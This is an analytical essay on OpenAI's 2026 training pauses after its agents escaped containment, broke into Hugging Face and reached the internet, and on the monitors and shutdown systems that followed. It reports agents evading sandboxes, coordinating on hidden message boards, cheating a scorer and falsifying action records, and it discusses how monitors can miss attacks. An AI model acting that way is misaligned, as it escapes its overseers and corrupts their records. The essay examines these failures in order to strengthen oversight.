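OpenAI had built a model to work unsupervised for very long periods, and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the test's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The model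 spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on the model's failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

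Like Uber's rerun of its fatal crash, this replay tested the failures that had led to the pause, but OpenAI ran it and knew what to look for. It published no counts. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

OpenAI didn't say when the pause began or ended, only that access had started to return several weeks before 20 July. Nobody outside the company could have checked the conditions for restoring access. But OpenAI volunteered embarrassing details that outsiders would probably not have learned otherwise, which counts in its favour.

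### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible for a much worse failure, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they escaped, coordinated through an improvised message board, and entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended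 to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the tests. It disclosed in a technical report on 26 August that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

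During that brief halt, responders repeated BOAC's mistake with the Comet by fixing the faults they knew about without finding out why the agents were attacking the service. The leaders handling the problem did not know how much the agents were communicating, although colleagues had seen some of the communication in May.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it continued

OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the intrusion. It then said little about its other training until 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

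By then OpenAI had already completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. OpenAI gave no start or end date for the pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model.

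| Work inside OpenAI | What the company did | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | Paused it immediately after the incident | Some work resumed under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks | Pause described in the past tense |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Delayed it | Still on hold |
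| Training, testing and staff use of Astra | From 7 August, paused whatever fell short of new security rules | Many tasks paused, others running |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Used them to check model behaviour and safeguards | Continuing |
| Other research and customer products | Announced no halt | Continuing |

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had confirmed that product work and other research were continuing. Preparations for releasing Astra also continued. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was testing whether its safeguards were strong enough for a model with Astra's abilities, and that government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test Astra. These tests are a sensible use of a pause, but they also bring Astra closer to sale.

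Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or limiting some work but neither was stopping, though the leading companies had all signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

OpenAI's choice of what to stop fits the danger fairly well. The intrusion began in tests where models could run code, and OpenAI paused that kind of work first. Reinforcement learning carried a similar risk, because agents had built their first message board during training runs in May. OpenAI also had a reason to keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, since customers get a version with safeguards that the tests had left off. In OpenAI's own preliminary results from a test built after the incident, models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold with the ChatGPT setup (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

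OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended, which makes it harder to assess. When a company announces a halt on its first day, outsiders can catch it restarting early or quietly changing its conditions. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks because the repairs took that long or because the company had chosen that length beforehand.

### Thirty minutes, and "more evidence of alignment"

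OpenAI did not publish a separate list of exit criteria for the two-week pause. The August announcement describes security rules that work must meet before it resumes, and more general aims for the largest run.

Some of the rules are specific enough to audit. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools. The monitors examine the model's internal activity, its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works (its chain of thought). OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

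Agents can do a lot in an hour. In July they exchanged an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. A response within an hour would still have been in time, because nearly three days passed between the first message on the agents' main board and the first time they ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

The rule also shifts the burden of proof. In June, responders confirmed that something odd was happening but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it if the monitor had classed the activity as a serious breach. The main weakness is that the first 30 minutes start only when the system flags the behaviour, so a monitor that misses an attack altogether can still meet its target for alert times.

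OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also wrote that, for its review of old records, it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the monitor now in use includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch a different attack.

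Models could also learn to leave their intentions out of their written reasoning. Forlini reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters the company designs its training to reduce that risk.

The condition for starting the largest run was much vaguer. OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to study how models behave, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment means making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. OpenAI named no test, score or reviewer for this evidence, and almost any favourable result would count as "more". In its technical report, OpenAI promised thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training, but did not publish them.

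This gap is serious because the deepest cause lay in alignment. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding illicit shortcuts, which may have made the July behaviour more likely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warning that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's requirements were clearest on containing and monitoring its models and vaguest on whether the models would still try to escape.

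OpenAI could have named the tests it planned to run and said what result would keep the run on hold, although there is a fair defence of its vagueness. Alignment has no accepted measure comparable to a liver enzyme count, and a company that commits to a bad measure may end up training models to pass it.

### What the monitoring costs

According to OpenAI, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their answers and actions. The figure varies widely between tasks, and it applies only to monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

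If OpenAI really pays this, the expense is substantial and continuing, and the company has a reason to cut it once public attention fades. But a careless developer would pay about the same for the same monitors, so the cost alone is weak evidence that OpenAI is careful. A careless developer could also publish the 20% figure and monitor much less. An outside auditor with access to the computing records could detect this, but OpenAI did not announce such an audit.

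### Six days of outside review

Pressure for an outside account of the intrusion grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement on a review with METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked for the review.

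Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards of May and the days up to 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

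The three researchers agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how those models reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had requested the question about whether ExploitGym's design contributed. The terms left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The review therefore couldn't establish whether it was safe to resume training.

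Their access was good within those limits, and it improved. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in all. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. They also checked for missing records by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This check would have made it hard for a company to show reviewers only a flattering selection of records.

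The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigation was therefore limited by METR's own standard.

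OpenAI did not pay the reviewers, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. It could remove any non-public information from their report. The reviewers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One removal they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main research model, which is close to the question a safety reviewer would most want answered. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings.

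### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. The reviewers also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the board, and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

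The agents had developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All those the reviewers found were small experiments. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, which is encouraging for OpenAI's plan to monitor it but is not evidence of how later models will behave.

The reviewers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts for these findings, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

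*OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the investigators' warning that their reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful cross-check. More time would also have helped, since three people with six days on site could read only a small fraction of the material themselves.

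The METR and Redwood review was only partly independent. The reviewers publicly contradicted OpenAI's first explanation and listed the restrictions it had placed on them, which a captured examiner would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI chose the period under review, controlled the evidence and had a say over the text. The NTSB faces none of those limits when it investigates an airline. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had fixed the conditions that allowed it.

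### What OpenAI's own report left out

OpenAI's technical report covered a longer period, from the first signs in spring to the shutdowns in July. It made damaging admissions about the warnings in May and June. The outside reviewers' terms would not have let them supply most of this information. Forlini noted that the report omitted the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents, code samples, and the agents' actual messages. OpenAI quoted several messages in its accompanying blog post.

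On 7 August OpenAI said, accurately, that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". But according to the report, on 19 July an unreleased model from the same family as Astra had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to an OpenAI internal service. OpenAI stressed that this was a distinct model with different later training. Readers who had thought the Astra pause and the July incident were unconnected did not learn of the link until 26 August. The 19 July access fell six days outside the period that METR and Redwood could examine.

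A further omission came to light in September, when The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that outside researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits on a German-language programmers' site to OpenAI agents, which had used it in May as another message board for sharing ways to cheat. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without making it public, perhaps because they wanted to finish investigating first. But the researchers found the edits by searching the open web, with no access to OpenAI's systems. Anyone who had read the August report as a full account of the agents' unauthorised communication now had reason to doubt that it was complete.

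Regulators had little part in this, although *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage. Inside the company, an advisory group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs. OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent, but the committee is part of the organisation it oversees.

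### Why did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI based its explanation partly on its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework then required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

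If so, the Astra pause resembles Intellia's halt under its trial rules, since OpenAI had committed to it in advance. Unlike a laboratory result, though, "cannot rule out" is a judgement OpenAI makes about its own model. The company can't be accused of setting the threshold for pausing too high here, since it acted before it was sure.

The framework explains the two-week training pause less well. The pause had ended by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. That conclusion cannot have prompted the pause, although earlier test results might have. The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident, or the weaknesses it exposed, had more to do with the pause than the formal finding on Astra did, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

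OpenAI also had a simpler, self-interested reason to pause. By 19 July agents had administrator control of part of its research systems, and the company had to rebuild those systems. Even a developer with no concern for the public would hesitate to train its most valuable models on computers that other models had broken into. This self-interest makes it more believable that the pause was for real repairs, but it also makes the pause weaker evidence of restraint.

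OpenAI may have paused partly to look responsible before selling shares to the public, but there is so far no direct evidence of this. A company preparing a listing gains from reassuring investors, but it also has reason to avoid announcing that its largest training run has no start date. A pause staged for investors would also probably have been announced while it was happening. OpenAI's statements about the pauses don't mention a listing, but that would be expected whether or not a listing influenced the decision.

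Scarce computing power is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the pause. A developer without enough chips for its largest run could delay it and cite safety, and the delay would look the same from outside. Pausing reinforcement learning also frees computers for other work, so it may be less of a sacrifice than it appears. OpenAI said the safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research and that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but it didn't say how it used the idle computers. Using them to rebuild and test the safeguards would support the safety explanation, while using them to serve customers or train other models would mean the pause was partly a change of schedule.

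OpenAI could have settled much of this by publishing the dates of the two-week pause and letting an auditor see how it used its computers during that time. On 26 August it reported that some research was slowly resuming and that the largest run was still on hold. It halted training again in September.

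## OpenAI's second training pause, September and October 2026

On 20 September 2026, less than five weeks after OpenAI described its tighter research security, one of its internal research models reached the internet from a restricted training environment. While trying to answer a research question, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models but did not announce a halt to the products it sells.

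The escape apparently did little harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 25 September that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In June OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious test continue, but this time the company halted training after a near miss. That is better evidence of caution than a halt after a disaster, when a company has little choice.

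But OpenAI was under heavy pressure when it announced the pause. Australian authorities had learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US federal websites over the summer.

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised job could not, by itself, get unauthorised access to the internet. It had only started installing the stronger protections, and the September gap was a configuration error rather than a compromised job. Still, that one error let a model escape, which suggests that nobody had tested the barrier hard enough before OpenAI resumed work after the earlier pause.

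### An 11-day pause and a 22-day gap

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company's incident report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. To outside observers, it looked like a response to the news about federal websites, because OpenAI announced it just after that news, on 25 September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
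|---|---|---|
| 20 September | A research model contacts an outside chatbot | By 27 September |
| 20 September | OpenAI's halt begins | 25 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra and publishes guidelines on safety cases | The same day |
| 29 September | OpenAI holds its developer conference | The same day |
| 1 October | Training resumes | 23 October |

OpenAI's public position from 25 September until 23 October was that training was on hold, but it was on hold for only six of those 28 days.

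Nobody outside OpenAI can see a training run begin, so outsiders have to rely on the company to report the end of a pause as promptly as the beginning. By contrast, anyone at an airport can see a grounded jet take off, and Sarepta announced the return of Elevidys on the day the FDA recommended it.

If a company promises to announce a restart at once, its silence is evidence that training is still paused. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that training has resumed by a certain day. If the company would announce a restart at once 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the company would keep quiet for three weeks either way, hearing nothing leaves the chance at 50%. After October 2026, observers have reason to think that OpenAI's silence during a pause doesn't show whether training has resumed.

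OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold some details. While testing its defences, it had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Publishing the flaw before Brotli's maintainers released a fix would have endangered everyone who used it. But OpenAI could have announced on 1 October that training had resumed, without mentioning Brotli, and published the technical account later.

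The delay also weakens any claim that the pause was meant to reassure the public as an audited halt would. Politicians and executives were debating an industry-wide slowdown that autumn, and for three weeks they had good reason to believe that a leading developer's training was still paused when it had already resumed.

### What stopped, and what went on

OpenAI suspended training, evaluations (tests of a model's abilities and behaviour), and tool use by its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted internal use of its most advanced models as well as reinforcement learning. The restriction on tools suits the danger of a model reaching other computers, because a model that can only write text to a researcher has far fewer ways to do so.

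The phrase "most capable models" let OpenAI decide which work the halt covered. The company could keep training smaller models, and outsiders had no list of what was covered and what wasn't. OpenAI could also still sell or launch anything it had already trained.

On Monday 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying the release of one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also been the problem with the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff in the summer.

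This delay was a separate decision from the training pause, and outsiders could check it more easily, because customers can see whether a model is on sale. The timing was awkward for the company because Altman was due to give the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco the next day, when a new model would have had an unusually attentive audience. But on the same day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump, where a delay on safety grounds would have been useful to mention. OpenAI didn't publish the standard that the model had missed, so the delay shows that the company was willing to hold back a launch but not how it decides when to do so.

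The conference went ahead two days before training resumed. A short halt to training has almost no effect on the current business of a company whose income depends on finished models. It mainly delays the next model. OpenAI later said in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible in an industry where rivals release models every few weeks, but the pause lasted only 11 days, about 3% of a year, and staff could spend some of that time on work the halt didn't cover.

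### What had to be true before training resumed

In a public statement on 25 September, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Like other promises to wait for confidence, this commits the company to very little, and any new safeguard counts as additional. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, which was candid and made the halt sound less like a permanent fix.

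The incident report was more specific, stating that work would resume after OpenAI had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An outsider could at least ask whether these tests took place. But a company can complete a test and get a bad result, and the reported condition did not specify any result that would have kept the pause in force.

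For the tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before restarting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should be isolated. These findings closely match what the agents did in July, and OpenAI searched more widely than if it had only replayed the September escape.

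The Brotli flaw is the best public evidence that the tests were serious. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one and published a record of the flaw. A company that only pretended to test its defences would have struggled to find an unknown weakness in software that much of the web relies on, and outsiders can confirm the discovery without access to OpenAI's offices.

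It is harder to know what the agents missed. Engineers can estimate this by having two teams search separately and comparing their results. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently, but copies of one model probably don't. They tend to notice and overlook the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

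OpenAI's strongest models, used as attackers, can try more approaches in a week than most human testers could. But the next training run is meant to produce a model more capable than they are. A container that holds today's best model might not hold its successor, and the run will gradually turn one into the other. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it now has its strongest models test the containment continually. There is also a small chance that a model asked to report every exit would conceal one. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the agents in July had experimented with falsifying records of their actions, so it would be sensible to have another developer's model or human specialists repeat part of the search.

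OpenAI's third condition is that frontier models no longer have live internet access in training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model that will browse the web for customers must therefore practise on a substitute. The restriction is a real sacrifice if the substitute is worse, and it addresses the fault that led to the pause more directly than another filter would. An auditor could also test it by looking for any connection between the training computers and outside networks.

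Yet the September model was also in a restricted environment, and it got out through a gap its engineers hadn't noticed. When engineers call a model offline, they are describing what they intend, and somebody has to keep checking that it is true.

As its last condition, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped and would instead start a new run with additional improvements to alignment. Abandoning that model partly corrects the vagueness about alignment in OpenAI's August conditions. If training had taught the model to look for forbidden shortcuts, continuing from the same point might have preserved that behavior.

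How much OpenAI gave up depends on how far the old run had progressed and where the new one started. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a "fresh run" could mean restarting from scratch or from a copy saved a few days earlier. Outsiders would also want to know what result would show the new model was better. A lower rate of attempted escapes in tests would be encouraging, provided OpenAI hadn't used the same tests in training.

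### The stop that failed

The monitoring system worked well on 20 September. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown then failed to take effect, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

The alert came in half the time that OpenAI's August rules allowed. If it had the highest priority and staff couldn't show that it was false, the run should have ended about two hours earlier than it did. The rules' deadlines for noticing and deciding don't help if the stop command doesn't work and nobody confirms that the model has stopped.

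OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself. Railway brakes similarly stop a train when the brake line loses pressure. This is the right design for a safety device, because a breakdown causes a delay instead of an uncontrolled run.

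The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. Based on the September timings, a working system and an immediate decision would have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of 168. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have been spent detecting the behaviour, so OpenAI would now gain much more from faster detection than from faster stopping.

The speed is OpenAI's own figure. How often the system works when needed matters more, and regular drills could measure that. If 100 unannounced drills all succeeded, observers could be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 3% of the time. A company could publish the drill results without revealing how the mechanism works, and an outside examiner could choose when to hold the drills.

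### Who outside OpenAI checked the repairs?

OpenAI's own containment tests led to the restart. In its account of the restart, Reuters named no outside body that had examined the repaired environment first. OpenAI had done better in August, when outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped it validate its understanding of the Hugging Face incident.

METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the July agents, published the results of a separate pilot review on 22 October, the day before OpenAI disclosed the restart. In that review, done earlier in the year, they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

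That review is useful evidence about the kind of fault that OpenAI's own staff can overlook, but it can't show whether the September repairs worked. It also lacks a last step, in which the investigators return to check the company's report that it has closed the hole they found. A second visit takes little work compared with the first, because they already know where to look. FedEx needed an FAA-approved procedure to return an MD-11 to service, and a letter telling the agency that it had fitted the new bearings would not have been enough.

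On 2 November, a month after training resumed, OpenAI announced that an outside security firm, Cathedral, would help test its defences. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models and work alongside its staff, which should give them good access, but their work could not have informed the restart. In the announcement, Cathedral's chief executive praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", although the joint tests had not yet begun. Cathedral may still find serious flaws after endorsing its client in public, but outsiders would learn more from a firm that had agreed in advance to publish whatever it found.

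Some of the most independent evidence came from people OpenAI had not invited. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of impact. Outside researchers like these can find traces that agents leave on other people's computers, but they can't see a run that stays inside OpenAI's network. If the new containment works, agents will leave fewer traces for them to find.

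### From a single pause to a standing rule

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to explain in writing why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before proceeding with it. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations when a model misbehaves.

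The wording left OpenAI a good deal of freedom. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules, so it had at most a draft standard when training resumed three days later. A safety case written that week, while engineers waited to restart, would have been open to Feakins and colleagues' criticism of "paper safety".

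OpenAI conceded, with good reason, that it would be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. An aircraft will be much the same a year after its safety case is written, whereas an AI system changes throughout training, which is meant to give it abilities it didn't have when its case was written.

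One answer is to limit how long the argument remains valid. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case for a released model required a new case once the model had improved by a certain amount. A developer could do the same within a training run by stating at the start which test scores would invalidate the case, and stopping when the model reached them. As with Intellia's pause under its trial rules, the decision would then depend less on how alarmed the managers felt.

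*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, made some of this company policy. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to customers, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains models offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

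These are standing rules in a way the September promise was not. All frontier training runs now begin disconnected, so OpenAI no longer waits for an escape before disconnecting one. At least for one kind of failure, a job also stops automatically, without depending on a manager's judgement. But stopping a single job is a much smaller decision than suspending training across the company. OpenAI's managers still decide when several incidents justify a wider halt and when it should end. They can also revise the policy, as Anthropic revised its early promise to pause.

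OpenAI could bind itself more firmly by naming a person or body with the power to refuse a restart, publishing what that person or body must see, and promising to announce the restart within a day. That promise would take almost no effort and would have closed the October gap.

OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its competitors. In a policy paper in September, it said it would seek compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". By 1 December it was proposing a series of shared capability thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

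One of the measures OpenAI suggested is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better predictors score lower. Outsiders could check this if they had access to the model and a text it had never seen. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at getting past restrictions without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, which would matter more for the kind of training it paused in September.

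OpenAI supports shared rules, arguing that a developer that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. This argument serves the company's interest, since a rule for everyone would reduce the disadvantage of its own restraint, but it can still be right. Coordination between developers also carries legal risk. TechSpot reported that after Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a slowdown, their agreement helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A law that required every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid much of that risk.

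### What governments did, and what they could have done

No government ordered OpenAI to stop training in September, and OpenAI didn't need any government's approval to resume. Several governments could have asked for information, but only one proposed US law would have given officials a routine way to check whether training had stopped.

| Authority or proposal | Could it have verified the pause? | Could it have prolonged the pause? |
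|---|---|---|
| White House | Only with OpenAI's cooperation | Only by informal pressure |
| California, under SB 53 | No, though it might have received a confidential incident report | No |
| European Commission | Partly, by requesting information | Only after an evaluation that found a serious risk |
| Senate investigators | After the event, by demanding records | No |
| MONITOR Act, if passed | Not as a routine matter | It could delay a release |
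| SAFE AI Act, if passed | Yes, through evaluators inside the company | Yes, by limiting how fast capabilities grow |

In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay releasing Astra. The official didn't claim to have checked the decision. In September Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But in the same week he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead.

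Trump's position made OpenAI's pause more clearly voluntary than an airline's grounding, because the company was not preempting an expected order. It also meant that nobody in the administration was likely to object when training resumed. The government was not always so passive, since the Commerce Department took action on Anthropic's models.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. For an incident on 20 September, the deadline would have been 5 October, four days after training resumed. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests.

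The September escape may not have qualified in any case. Most of the law's definition concerns incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Finding a badly configured filter and asking a chatbot a question probably doesn't meet that standard. SB 53's penalties for misleading statements could matter more to a pause. If a developer told the public that dangerous training had stopped when it hadn't, the state attorney general might have a case.

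In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for the computing used to train a model. Its Preparedness Framework does not, and can go beyond what the law requires. Outsiders may find some of OpenAI's strictest commitments in the Preparedness Framework, where they have the least legal force.

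The European Commission had stronger powers to request information, and could have asked OpenAI for the dates of the pause and the evidence behind the restart, at least where these concerned models intended for the European market. But an 11-day pause would almost certainly have ended before the Commission's understaffed AI Office finished the evaluation required before it could demand safety measures.

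The Hugging Face break-in prompted a Senate investigation. Senators can compel a company to produce records, so they could establish when training stopped and restarted, but they would learn this months later and could not keep the computers switched off. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues examined would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act requires approval before release, which is too late for a model that escapes during training.

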